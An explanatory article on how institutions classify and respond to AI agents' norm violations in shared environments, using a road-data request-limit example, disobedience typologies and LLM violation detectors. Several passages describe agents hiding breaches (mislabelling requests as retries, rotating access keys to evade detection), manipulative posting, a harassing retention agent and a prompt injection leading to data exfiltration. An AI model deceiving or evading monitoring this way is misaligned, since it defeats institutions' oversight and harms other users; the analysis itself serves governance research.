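# Norm violations by AI agents in shared environments: telling accident from intent, and choosing a response

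## What is a norm violation by an AI agent, and why does intent matter?

An AI agent is a program that plans a step towards a goal, carries it out with the tools it has, and uses the result to decide what to do next. Most agents are now built around a large language model. Many work alongside other people's agents in shared environments, such as online marketplaces, social platforms and open-source code projects. These environments have rules, and an agent violates a norm when it breaks a rule that applies to it in its situation. It may do so because its code is faulty, because nobody gave it the rule, or because breaking the rule gives it an advantage.

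The vocabulary comes from research on normative multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science that studies how rules can guide populations of autonomous programs. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a rule for what an agent must, may or must not do in a given situation. Unlike a technical constraint, a norm is something the agent is able to break. An institution is the body or software that sets norms in an environment, monitors them and imposes sanctions. It might be another program, or a platform company with a moderation team. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) defines a sanction as a reaction to a violation or to compliance that mainly aims to promote compliance. Rewards therefore count too, though sanctions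 for misbehaving agents are mostly penalties such as a fine, a smaller quota or a suspension.

Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and can change or stop it. The operator matters more when an agent misbehaves than an employer does when an employee misbehaves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents have transient identities and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. The report therefore asks for an identifiable party who is accountable for each agent.

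### Where agents of different operators meet

Some of these meetings are already routine. Reid and colleagues describe retailers whose pricing systems react to competitors' live prices many times a day, in a marketplace that Amazon governs. Contributors to OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, use coding agents to write much of the project's code in parallel, under a common licence and the maintainers' review. Customers' own agents have also begun to appear as "users" of companies' service agents. An operator in these settings controls only its own agent. Reid and colleagues caution that the market is young. In their consultations with industry, organisations seldom built systems in which agents coordinate by design, and many encounters between agents happen through shared documents, calendars or code.

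Moltbook, a discussion site where agents post, comment and vote while humans watch, is the best-known example of 2026. It opened on 28 January. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* (2026) reports that the site claimed about 2.8 million registered agents by the time Meta bought it in March. Two independent studies found far fewer active agents, and reporters found that people had directed much of the posting. A viral post there is therefore weak evidence of what an agent does unprompted, but the site is still an example of agents from many operators sharing one set of rules.

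Competition gives agents in shared environments a reason to break rules. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, cite earlier work in which agents that optimised for engagement on social media learned to post misleading content, and agents that sought influence on Moltbook posted manipulative content to win votes. This behaviour benefited the agents' operators but harmed everyone else who used the platforms.

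### Why institutions leave rules breakable

Suppose a city's data service supplies live road information (closures, traffic, free loading bays) to the agents of courier firms, taxi companies and private users. Each agent may send at most 100 requests a minute, because heavier use slows responses for everyone. One morning an agent sends 400 requests in a minute.

The service could have prevented this by refusing the 101st request. Researchers call this regimentation, which means making a forbidden act technically impossible instead of punishing it afterwards. The service could also answer the extra requests, record the breach and respond later, which is enforcement after the fact. Nardin and colleagues trace this distinction to Jones and Sergot in 1993, and report two kinds of regimentation that Minsky identified in 1991. Interception controls the messages an agent can send, as a cap on requests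 does, and takes away some of the agent's autonomy. Compilation controls the agent's internal states. It requires access to every agent's internals, which an institution rarely has when different operators have built the agents differently.

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) lists three ways to assign enforcement: to a single authority, to a subset of agents with the power to act against others, or to agents that apply the norms to themselves. Agents sometimes enforce norms on their peers without any such design. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that potentially risky instructions in Moltbook posts were more likely than others to draw written replies from agents enforcing a norm. The study did not trace whether any agent behaved differently afterward.

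Institutions often police breaches because they can't block them. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting all actions, so that breaches can't occur, is often difficult or impossible. A data service can enforce a request limit by counting requests. But "do not post deceptive product claims", a norm in Ye and Steinhardt's simulated social platform, can't be enforced by counting, because someone has to judge whether a claim is deceptive.

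Rules also leave gaps. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that constraints can exactly cover every desirable and undesirable situation only in small, controlled environments. Human law has the same problem. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how, as societies grow, any scheme that sorts punishable from permitted conduct develops ambiguities, gaps and conflicts, so people come to need an identifiable body to settle them and adapt the scheme to new circumstances. The essay therefore predicts that attempts to write laws and norms into AI systems in advance will almost surely fail.

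Breaking a norm is sometimes right. *Governing Governance* (2017) argues against regimentation with the standard example of a driver who exceeds the speed limit in an emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues add the example of a robot guide dog whose user orders it forward at a green light. The robot detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. A robot that could not disobey would have led its user into the road. Slavkovik and colleagues also warn that institutions may turn norms into constraints in digital environments simply because blocking an act is easy there. People who share the environment then lose the ability to break a bad rule. This can infringe their rights and, the researchers think, make society less safe.

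Regimentation still makes sense in some cases. Reid and colleagues count narrow permissions among the practices that carry over well from human organisations to agents, and where no circumstances could justify an act, blocking it is simpler than punishing it. The data service could combine the two approaches by refusing everything above 1,000 requests a minute, the point at which its servers fail, and leaving the range between 100 and 1,000 to enforcement.

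### One breach, six causes

The 400 requests could have come about in at least six ways.

| Version | What lies behind the 400 requests | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty retry loop | A request times out, the agent's code resends it at once, and each failure sets off more attempts | Repair of the code |
| Ignorance of the limit | The service cut the limit from 500 to 100 last week and announced the change on a page that the agent never loads | A clearer notice, for instance in the service's replies |
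| Covert attempt to outpace rivals | A courier firm's agent checks constantly for free loading bays so as to book them first, and labels the extra requests as retries so that they pass for a fault | A penalty larger than the gain, and closer monitoring |
| Emergency on behalf of a user | A passenger has chest pains, and the agent checks every route to the nearest hospitals | Acceptance of the breach, perhaps an emergency allowance |
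| Open protest | The agent attaches a note to each extra request, under its own name, saying that the limit shuts out small couriers, and it accepts a suspension | A review of the limit |
| Provocation | The agent announces its count on the service's public message board and gives no reason; a suspension is the point of the exercise | A sanction that brings no attention |

The request count is the same in every row, and so is the delay for everyone else. But a faulty retry loop will keep exceeding the limit after a fine until somebody fixes the code, and a code fix won't stop a courier firm that profits from the extra requests. If the service treats the second version as cheating, it punishes an operator for the service's own poor notice, and the next agent to miss the notice will exceed the limit too. Slavkovik and colleagues say that unintentional violations suggest agents cannot easily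 tell which rules are in place or to whom they apply, while the reasons behind deliberate violations can show where the management of the norms needs to improve. They build on this with a formal classification that distinguishes several kinds of deliberate violation.

Changing the rule is the remedy an institution most easily overlooks, because it means admitting the rule was flawed. Researchers have tried to automate part of this process. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) outlines a supervision component that monitors a running multi-agent system, evaluates its behaviour against the current norms and decides which norms to revise. In the road-data example, such a component might detect that small couriers keep breaching the limit at the same hour each morning. Deciding whether it is wise to raise the limit would still require knowing whether the couriers acted from need, protest or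 greed.

Nardin and colleagues work through a similar problem in an imagined market for solar power. Three neighbours pool their output because a broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour if they supply at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, and $0.02 if they supply less. One neighbour's panel fails because she skipped its servicing, and all three receive the lower price. The other two may demand compensation, suggest regular servicing, or let the matter go because she has been a conscientious partner. In another episode, the broker diverts the neighbours' supply to a factory that pays more. Suggesting maintenance would be absurd there, but the neighbours could take legal action, criticise the broker publicly or switch to another one. Both episodes breach a commitment to supply energy, but which reaction makes sense depends on what caused the breach.

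The word "intent" needs care when the violator is a program. Reid and colleagues say that an agent "plans" when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning in a human, without implying that it has understanding or moral agency. "Covert attempt" and "protest" can be read in the same limited sense. Whether the law should go further is disputed. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose.

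### The case for ignoring intent

An institution could respond to violations without separating accidents from intentional acts. It could charge every operator for the delay its agent caused, or suspend every agent that passes the limit. Strict liability in law works this way, making a person pay for harm whether or not they were careless or meant it. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* compares AI agents to farm animals, whose owner is responsible for any damage they cause, without anyone examining the animals' intent.

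Shortly after its sale to Meta, Moltbook replaced five simple rules with a long legal document that makes users "solely responsible" for what their agents do or fail to do, as Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook* (2026) reports. This applies regardless of intent, knowledge or how much control the user exercised, according to Metro Libre's *Moltbook actualiza sus condiciones para responsabilizar a los usuarios de las acciones*.

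Ayres and Balkin (2024), two law professors at Yale, make the fullest argument for disregarding an AI agent's intent. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* argues that today's AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depended on intent, a firm might escape it by using a program instead of a person. Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies behind agents to objective standards of conduct, which apply whatever anyone intended. These standards include strict liability and negligence (the failure to take reasonable care). An operator whose agent does the work of a trustee or adviser would have to meet the highest standard of care.

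Ayres and Balkin also explain why courts care about intent in humans. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant understood that his words put others in fear. Without this requirement, people unsure of what the law allows would avoid saying things they have a right to say. Requiring proof of a defendant's state of mind protects liberty but leaves some harm unpunished. A program has no such liberty to lose and does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit, so the usual reason for asking about intent does not apply to it.

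Charging for each request is simple for the road-data service, which needs only a counter and a price list. The covert courier gains nothing by labelling its requests as retries, because a retry costs as much as any other request. No one has to diagnose the faulty loop, because the bill gives its operator a reason to fix it.

The chilling effect moves to the operator, though. A taxi company that pays for every excess request, whatever the cause, has reason to tell its agent never to exceed the limit, and the passenger with chest pains suffers for it. Ramakrishnan, also a law professor at Yale, raises a related objection on a larger scale. He prefers negligence for AI because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. An operator under strict liability pays for all the harm its agent does but cannot collect for all the good, so it may hold back useful agents.

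Harm is also a poor predictor of future violations. The faulty loop and the covert courier slow the service equally today, but the loop will cause no more trouble once it is fixed, while the courier may try again and hide it better. A covert attempt made in a quiet minute delays nobody, so a rule that responds only to harm would miss it.

The two positions overlap. Ayres and Balkin disregard the program's intent but still consider the human's. On their view, someone who designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure would act with malice in the legal sense. A finding of negligence also depends on causes, since a court must ask whether a careful operator would have tested the retry loop. The case for ignoring intent is therefore stronger for compensation, and perhaps for the first emergency response, because a suspension stops a flood of requests regardless of who or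 what started it. The data service could bill all six operators for the delay and still send one a repair notice, apologize to another and suspend a third for a month.

Those further decisions are worth making only if the service can tell the versions apart with reasonable effort, and a single log entry will seldom be enough. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, mechanisms that set penalties one report at a time could not separate occasional mistakes from systematic abuse. Using an agent's record over many rounds worked better.

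## Which kinds of violation have been distinguished?

Slavkovik and colleagues give the fullest list of the kinds of violation AI agents commit. They separate unintentional violations from disobedience, their word for breaking a norm on purpose, and divide disobedience into four types. They based the types on a comparison of six invented examples, three of which involve a speeding driverless car.

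### Four types of disobedience

One of the cars is a taxi that exceeds a 50 km/h limit on an empty, dry road to shorten the trip. It speeds because it doubts that anyone will see it, or because the time saved is worth the fine. Slavkovik and colleagues call this direct disobedience, and they put a house robot in the same class. The robot's owner has had two beers and asks for another, but the robot's battery is low and it heads for the charging station, since the owner may be too drunk to notice. This is direct disobedience because the robot counts on going unnoticed, even though a low battery sounds like an excuse and keeping a beer from a drunk owner sounds like a justification.

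Another taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency. It would speed whether or not anyone was watching, it can justify the decision, and it expects the authorities to cancel the fine. This is a norm exception, as is the guide dog's refusal to lead its user in front of a car.

The remaining car always drives above the speed limit, whatever it is. Its owner wants to show the world that a rich person can afford to ignore the law. This is trolling, which is open disobedience without any argument for it.

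The example of civil disobedience involves a social media platform whose automated moderator bans users for explicit images, including images of female nipples. Activists post such images anyway, because videos about breast self-examination and pictures of breastfeeding serve public health. They post openly and accept the ban. If enough people come to believe the platform should lift the bans, it may lose advertisers. Here humans disobey and the AI system enforces the rule, so the typology covers both humans and AI systems.

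The researchers compare the kinds of violation on four points. The table shows this comparison and gives the matching version of the 400 requests to the road-data service for each kind.

| Kind | Argument offered | Publicity | Sanction | Expectation | Road-data version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unintentional violation | Excuse | Indifferent | Wants to avoid it | None | Ignorance of the limit; with difficulty, the faulty retry loop |
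| Direct disobedience | None | Hides the breach | Wants to avoid it | None | Covert attempt to outpace rivals |
| Norm exception | Justification | Indifferent | Wants to avoid it | That no duty applied in this case | Emergency on behalf of a user |
| Civil disobedience | Explanation | Wants the breach seen | Accepts it | A change of the rule | Open protest |
| Trolling | None | Wants the breach seen | Accepts it | A change of the sanction | Provocation |

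An honest mistake and a norm exception look alike in publicity and sanction, as do civil disobedience and trolling. The two kinds in each pair differ only in argument and expectation, and a language model can easily write any argument.

A general norm produces a concrete duty for a particular agent only when the norm's conditions hold and no other norm overrides it. Logicians say that the duty "detaches" from the norm. In a norm exception, such as the taxi with the sick passenger, the agent expects that no duty detached, which would mean that it broke no norm. The institution that Slavkovik and colleagues design instead records a breach and waives the sanction, so that its records still show how often emergencies occur.

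Two other entries in the table are less convincing. One is "a change of the sanction" for the owner of the speeding car, who presumably likes fines as they are because paying them is a way to show off. That entry makes more sense as advice to the institution, since a fine that offenders enjoy paying does not deter them. The other is direct disobedience, for which the table lists no argument, although according to the accompanying text these agents can offer excuses or explanations, but never justifications. The text is more realistic, since a courier's agent that labels its extra requests as retries has prepared a false excuse in advance.

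Slavkovik and colleagues also model how an agent chooses between obeying and the different ways of disobeying. The agent compares two options at a time and adds up two weights for each. An option's justifying weight measures how strongly the agent's reasons support it over the alternative, and its requiring weight measures how strongly they count against choosing the alternative. The agent rules out an option when the alternative's requiring weight exceeds that option's justifying weight.

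For the banned images, the options are to obey, to post quietly, or to post in protest. In the researchers' illustrative numbers, obeying drops out because the weight against it is 5 and the weight for it is 4. Posting quietly drops out by 4 to 3. The 3 in its favour consists of 2 for a lower risk of detection and 1 for a milder expected sanction. If the platform punished open protest more harshly and that 1 became a 2, the total would rise to 4 and posting quietly would stay in contention. An institution that punishes protest harshly may therefore get fewer open breaches and more hidden ones.

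### Excuses, justifications and explanations

In this typology, an explanation clarifies how the disobedience came about. A justification gives a reason why the institution should not impose a sanction. An excuse is a claim that obeying was outside the agent's control. The protesting agent's note to the road-data service is an explanation, since the agent asks for a new limit and not for leniency. The passenger's chest pains are a justification. Slavkovik and colleagues borrow here from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who distinguishes the reasons people give for intentional acts from the causes they give for unintentional ones, such as a violation caused by a faulty retry loop.

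*Representing Excuses in Social Dependence Networks* (Boella, Broersen and colleagues, 2009) draws on law and philosophy and subdivides excuses into five classes.

| Excuse | What the agent claims | Example from the road-data service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic | It did not know something relevant | It never loaded the page that announced the new limit |
| Power-based | It was unable to comply | It had no way to stop its own retry loop |
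| Norm-based | A conflicting norm took priority | Its contract with a hospital demanded constant route checks |
| Counts-as | The norm did not cover what it did | It read "requests" as new requests, without retries |
| Social-based | Others do the same | Rival couriers exceed the limit every morning |

Boella and colleagues judge an excuse by whether it preserves other agents' trust, and they think norm-based excuses do this better than counts-as excuses. This is plausible, because an agent that broke one promise to keep another still looks reliable, while an agent that excuses itself with a convenient reading of "requests" will probably find other convenient readings later.

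Several of these would not be excuses under the newer typology's definition, because an agent that puts one norm above another, or copies its rivals, has made a choice. For example, the guide dog's defence that safety outranks obedience is a norm-based excuse in the older scheme but a justification in the newer one. This difference matters because an accepted justification can cancel the sanction, while an excuse usually only softens the response. Slavkovik and colleagues know of the older classes but leave them for future work.

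The philosopher Bernard Gert recognised limited knowledge, duress, lack of time and institutional pressure as excuses for a violation. Institutional pressure is a problematic excuse for AI agents. An agent that exceeds a service's request limit because its operator told it to could claim this excuse, and if the service accepted it, any operator could excuse its agent by ordering the violation.

### Breaches that others would accept

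Gert also asked when breaking a moral rule is right. As Slavkovik and colleagues summarise him, a violation is strongly justifiable if all impartial and reasonable agents would publicly allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. They count the emergency taxi and the guide dog as strongly justifiable, and the other two speeding cars and the house robot as unjustifiable.

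Gert, in *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, explains what it means to "publicly allow" a violation through a two-step procedure. The judge first describes the violation using only its morally relevant features, such as the harms it causes or prevents, whether a better alternative exists, whether the situation is an emergency, and whether the person acts intentionally or only knowingly. The judge then compares a world in which everyone knows that violations of this kind are allowed with one in which everyone knows that they are not. Anyone who would break the rule but would not want others to know that they may do the same is making a special exception for themselves.

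The covert courier fails this test. If every courier knew that constant checking was allowed, they would all do it, the service would slow down, and nobody would get to the loading bays any sooner. The agent with the sick passenger passes. If its passenger were instead healthy but about to miss a flight to a daughter's wedding, some impartial people would allow 400 requests and others would not.

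Gert thinks such disagreements can be impossible to resolve, because people rank harms differently and disagree about how others would behave if they knew an act was allowed. For example, a lower speed limit slightly restricts the freedom of millions of drivers and will probably save some lives, and well-informed people weigh these effects differently.

None of the six examples is weakly justifiable, and the typology has no category for such a case. A violation counts as a norm exception only if the institution accepts its justification. The same wedding trip, made for the same reason, would therefore be an exception at a service that accepts the justification and direct disobedience at one that doesn't.

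Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, start from the agent's reason for breaking the norm. They list four reasons and illustrate each with a self-driving car:

- To protect the interests of the people it represents, the car crosses a solid line and avoids a crash that might injure its passenger.
- To serve their values, it drives at night without headlights, so that nosy neighbours cannot see when the passenger comes home.
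- In the public interest, it blocks a merging vehicle that would hold up an ambulance.
- In protest, it blocks the path of a visiting dignitary whose government violates human rights.

A reason alone does not make a breach acceptable, as the headlights example shows. The covert courier and the agent with the sick passenger even have the same reason, which is to promote the interests of the people they work for. Singh and Singh therefore add three tests, adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The objective test concerns the facts, here whether the passenger had chest pains. The subjective test concerns the agent's beliefs and intentions, here whether it believed the pains were an emergency when it sent the requests. The practical test concerns whether the act made sense in its setting. If ten requests would have been enough to find the fastest open route to a hospital, the other 390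 fail this test, even if the passenger was seriously ill.

Singh and Singh support their scheme with court cases, which they consider more reliable than surveys because the parties contest the facts at length. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a 1910 Vermont case, a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a stranger's dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The court held that necessity justified the trespass. The storm was an established fact, so they classify the case under objective validity.

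Other parts of the scheme have less support. Under "protest" they cite Muhammad Ali, who refused to be drafted for the Vietnam War. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the draft board had given no reason for denying him an exemption, so the case is weak evidence that courts accept protest as a ground for breaking the law. They also found no court cases on speeding to a hospital. They suppose that officials waive such violations when nobody is harmed, and that a driver who hurts someone on the way would probably not be forgiven. If so, the outcome matters as well as the motive, but the four types of disobedience don't take it into account.

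The car that blocks the dignitary also shows a disagreement about what counts as civil disobedience. Slavkovik and colleagues collect criteria from earlier writers, including narrowness, which means that protesters break only the norms they object to. The road-data protester meets this criterion because it exceeds the same limit it is protesting. The car does not, because its protest is not against the rule on blocking roads. A service that drops the criterion will have to accept that a protester may break any rule for any cause.

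### The operator's intent and the system's design

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) classify harmful behaviour by what the operator wanted rather than by the agent's reasons. They are developing a way to trace an agent to the account that runs it by placing distinctive signals in content the agent reads. The operator's intent matters most for this method because only a malicious operator will try to strip the signals out.

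When the operator is benign, they divide the harm by its source:

- Agent-side failures include a customer-retention agent that discovers that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates to harassment.
- Operator-side failures include retry loops without a limit and mandates as broad as "resolve all complaints".
- Environment-side failures begin with outside content, such as an instruction planted in a web page that makes a browsing agent send data to an attacker.

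When the operator is malicious, the harm has been classified by its target, which may be a computer system, an individual, a group, a shared resource or another AI system.

The faulty retry loop has an obvious place in this scheme, but not in the typology of disobedience. The scheme is less helpful with the covert courier, because the classification depends on who came up with the deception. If the firm told its agent to disguise the extra requests, the deception was the operator's plan. If the firm asked only for early bookings and the agent came up with the false labels, the same requests count as an agent-side failure under a benign operator.

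Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, makes a different distinction, between systems that people design for illicit ends and deviance that emerges unplanned when agents interact. He holds people directly responsible for the designed kind. Emergent deviance is harder to predict and to attribute to anyone, since agents that behave well individually may not do so together. His examples include pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market that independently learned to keep prices at a collusive level.

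A violation of this sort fits badly into a typology that examines one agent's reasons at a time. For example, 50 courier agents might each stay below 100 requests a minute but learn to send them all in the same second, just after the service updates its list of free bays. The service would fail every minute, although no agent had broken the request limit. Campedelli would still call this deviant, his term for behaviour that departs from technical or social expectations even if it violates no formal rule. He reserves "unlawful" for breaches of codified rules, including contracts, and "criminal" for acts that fall under criminal law. All three terms classify a violation by the kind of norm it breaks, regardless of motive.

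### When act, agent and operator fall into different classes

Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends another company's data service millions of queries an hour, slowing it down for everyone else. Suppose the company's terms set a query limit, and its servers begin refusing the agent's queries with a message stating the limit. The agent's goal is to collect a complete set of prices, so it spreads its queries over several access keys to avoid detection.

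The act breaches a contract, so in Campedelli's terms it is unlawful but not necessarily criminal. The agent's violation is unintentional until the refusals arrive, because the agent does not know the limit before then. It becomes direct disobedience once the agent has the message and starts to hide its queries. The operator wanted prices and made a mistake in the settings, so under the scheme of Chocron and colleagues the operator remains benign throughout.

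The company needs to classify the operator and the agent separately. If it looked only at the agent's concealment, it might wrongly accuse the operator of fraud. If it looked only at the operator's good faith, it would ask for a corrected query rate and close the matter, and the agent would turn to extra keys again the next time it hit a limit.

The typology of disobedience does not always separate an agent's motives from its owner's. Its example of an agent that trolls is a car that speeds for show, but all the evidence concerns the car's owner, who wants attention and does not care about punishment. The car may just be following a setting. This matters little to Slavkovik and colleagues, because they assume nothing about an agent's internal design and hold the agent accountable to the institution, but a real institution would want to know whether to deal with the car or the owner.

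### What the typology leaves out

Slavkovik and colleagues define a violation as unintentional when the agent did not know that there was a norm to consider. A malfunction does not fit this definition, since the agent with the faulty retry loop may have the limit of 100 stored in its instructions and still exceed it. Their account of excuses is broader and covers anything outside the agent's control, which would make the loop's violation unintentional. The simplest fix is to widen the definition to every breach that the agent did not choose. Even then, a broken agent may be unable to offer an excuse, and an unexplained breach counts as direct disobedience by default.

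An agent that obeys an instruction planted in a web page is harder to classify. It may know the norm, function normally and send the forbidden requests on purpose because it believes its operator wants them. Calling this disobedience leaves out the attacker, whom Chocron and colleagues regard as the proximate cause of the harm.

There is no class for carelessness either. The agent that missed the new request limit would be careless if its instructions mentioned that limits change from time to time and it skipped the notices to save a few seconds. It would not have known the limit, but it would have had reason to check. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) follows the philosopher Peels in holding that ignorance excuses fully only if the agent does not consider the relevant fact possible, either because it believes the opposite or because the question never came up. An agent that leaves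 the question open has only a partial excuse. The paper formalises only full excuses.

The table of types has no partial excuses, although excuses often reduce blame without removing it. *The Power of Excuses* points out that a good excuse may make it appropriate to forgo blame, or only to revise a judgment of how blameworthy someone is. The excuses people offer range from duress and ignorance to tiredness and a looming deadline.

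Recklessness raises a similar problem. An agent might start 50 searches in parallel without counting them, aware that together they could exceed the limit. It is not trying to break the limit, hide anything or send a message. Gert's question about acting "intentionally, or only knowingly" comes close to this case, but the typology offers only two options: unintentional violation, although the agent knew the risk, or direct disobedience, although it did not aim to break the rule.

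The operator-based scheme also fails to separate careless operators from careful ones. It classes both a firm that tested its retry loop for a month and a firm that never tested it as benign, because Chocron and colleagues chose not to consider whether the operator is responsible. For a service that deals with operators, a class for careless deployment would probably be the most useful addition to either scheme.

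Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge leaving out whistleblowing, which breaks a privacy norm, and sometimes a safety norm, to reveal a danger to the public. They left it out because they consider it specific to privacy, and they note that a whistleblower, unlike someone engaged in civil disobedience, can stay anonymous. But privacy is an important issue for agents that read their users' mail and files. Singh and Singh cite two court cases on the limits of confidentiality. In *Jaffee v. Redmond*, the US Supreme Court protected a therapist's notes from disclosure. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, a patient had told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill a woman, and later did. California's Supreme Court allowed her parents' claim against the psychiatrist, who had alerted campus police but had not warned her or her family.

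Suppose a courier firm's agent finds a plan in the firm's files to overload the road-data service during a rival's busiest hour, and sends the plan to the service anonymously. The agent wants the information known but its own identity hidden, so the single entry for publicity cannot describe the case. It has a justification and hopes to avoid a sanction, like an agent that claims an exception, but it also wants something to change, like a protester. It is also subject to two sets of norms, the firm's and the service's, whereas Slavkovik and colleagues assume only one. The firm would call the leak a breach of confidence, but the service would have no violation to record.

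## How is a violation detected and assigned a kind?

Slavkovik and colleagues turn their typology into a three-tier procedure that an institution could run on every event it observes. The institution first determines whether the event broke a norm, then assigns the violation a kind, and finally responds. They did not implement the procedure or test it experimentally, because they thought a toy system in a narrow domain would reveal no more about the design's weaknesses than conceptual analysis does. Evidence on whether an institution could carry out these steps must come from other research, most of which concerns detection.

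### From an event to a breach

The institution opens a case for every event it observes, lawful or not. Each case has an identifier and lists the actor, act, time, context and evidence, an account of what happened, and any argument the agent offers. At the road-data service, the context would include the agent's role and the limit in force, and the evidence would be the server log.

The institution then finds the duties that detach from the norms N in the context C, written Detach(N, C), and checks which of them the act violated. If it violated none, the agent obeyed and the institution closes the case. For example, if the service allows ambulance operators 500 requests a minute, an ambulance agent that sends 400 has violated no duty, so it needs no excuse.

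A breach with missing or contradictory information goes to triage. The institution labels the agent's argument as a justification, an explanation, an excuse, "none" or "unknown". "None" means the institution has confirmed that the agent offers no argument, and "unknown" means it can't tell yet. During triage, the institution can correct the account, add evidence and change the label. If the context turns out to be different, for example because the agent belongs to an ambulance operator, the institution works out the duties again and may find that there was no breach. It records the reason for each correction.

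The norms are separate from the enforcement policy, which sets the sanctions and determines which arguments the institution accepts. Because they are separate, a waived breach stays on record.

### The waiver check and the order of the rules

The institution validates an argument before relying on it. At a minimum, the argument must be relevant to the breach and consistent with the recorded account, and no highly reliable evidence may contradict it. This is a low standard, since the agent doesn't have to prove anything.

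The institution then waives the sanction if there is a breach, the agent offers a justification, the justification passes validation, and the enforcement policy permits a waiver in such cases. If the policy covers medical emergencies and nothing in the record contradicts the story, the agent with the sick passenger meets all four conditions, and its breach counts as a norm exception.

The institution tests every other breach against four rules in a fixed order and stops at the first that fits:

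1. The violation is unintentional if the agent offers an excuse and the excuse passes validation.
2. It is civil disobedience if the agent declares the breach publicly, gives an explanation that passes validation, presents the breach as a protest against the norm, and signals that it will accept the sanction.
3. It is trolling if the agent declares the breach publicly and offers no argument, and the record contains both signs of provocation, such as boasting, and evidence that the agent wants the sanction.
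4. It is direct disobedience in all other cases.

Under these rules, an agent must declare a breach for it to count as public, even if others have seen it. If a courier's excess requests appear on a public dashboard but it has declared nothing, it can't count as a protester or a troll.

The fourth rule has no conditions of its own, so an institution can class a breach as direct disobedience without evidence of concealment or gain. An accidental violator that offers no excuse, or can't support the one it offers, therefore ends up in the same class as the covert courier. The same happens to a protester that refuses to accept a suspension, a provocateur that gives a silly reason, and an agent with a true justification that the policy doesn't recognise. Cases still "unknown" after triage also go there.

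A good argument for this default is that every cheat would keep quiet if unexplained breaches counted as accidents. But the label "direct" then means only that the institution found no other explanation, so a service that counted "direct" cases to measure cheating would overestimate it. A separate class for unresolved breaches would prevent this overestimate, and the service could still sanction agents whose breaches fell into it. Slavkovik and colleagues instead require the institution to assign each breach exactly one of their kinds, but they let it reclassify a case when new evidence arrives, provided it records the change.

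### Two floods of retries

The faulty retry loop and the covert courier are the hardest of the six versions to tell apart, because both appear in the log as retries. Suppose each agent sends 40 original requests and 360 that it labels as repeats.

| Step | Faulty retry loop | Covert courier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case record | 400 requests in a minute, 360 of them labelled as retries | The same |
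| Norm and breach | The limit of 100 applies, and the agent exceeded it | The same |
| Triage | The agent offers no argument, but its operator, when asked, reports a fault in the code | The agent claims that its requests timed out |
| Validation | The server log shows the timeouts, so the excuse passes | The server log shows that the service answered the original requests, so the excuse fails |
| Waiver check | No justification, so no waiver | The same |
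| Kind | Unintentional | Direct disobedience |

The two cases differ only at validation, and only because the service logs its own timeouts. Without that log, nothing would contradict either excuse, so both would pass the minimal test and the courier would get away with its false labels. If the service required proof, both excuses would fail and the faulty loop would count as direct disobedience. A service with poor records has to choose between these two mistakes.

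The outcome for the faulty loop also depends on whether someone answers the service's question. If the operator is a small firm that doesn't read its mail at weekends, the case contains no excuse to validate, even though the timeouts are in the service's own log. Triage staff could add the fault to the record themselves, since the design lets them amend the argument, but they aren't required to.

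### Language models as detectors

The first tier assumes that the institution can recognise a breach. When counting is not enough to detect one, as with deceptive product claims, a language model will probably be the judge on a large platform.

He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*. They generated 80 stories about a family of four, each a list of 6 to 30 events such as someone entering a room or moving an object. They then asked three language models whether each of ten household norms had been violated. One norm bars young children from crawl spaces, and another requires whoever is closest to a ringing phone to answer it. Three people judged every story, and the researchers took the majority view as correct. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the majority 86% of the time, Mixtral 81% and Llama 2 58%.

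These accuracy figures overstate how well the models detect violations. ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that people saw, and reported one in 4% of the cases where people saw none. Together with its overall accuracy, these rates imply that people saw a violation in only about a fifth of the cases. A program that never reported a violation would therefore have been about 79% accurate, nearly as accurate as Mixtral and far more accurate than Llama 2.

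Some of the misses were cases where the model answered that a violation "cannot be determined", as ChatGPT-4 often did. He and colleagues counted this answer as "no violation" because their human judges never used it. The three-tier procedure would send such a case to triage, which seems a better use of the answer.

All three models recognised breaches of prohibitions more reliably than breaches of obligations. ChatGPT-4 was correct on 90% of the prohibitions and 83% of the obligations. He et al. suspect that prohibitions are more common in the text the models learned from. Another possible reason is that a breached obligation often leaves no event in the record. For example, to recognise that someone ignored the phone, a model has to detect that nobody picked it up.

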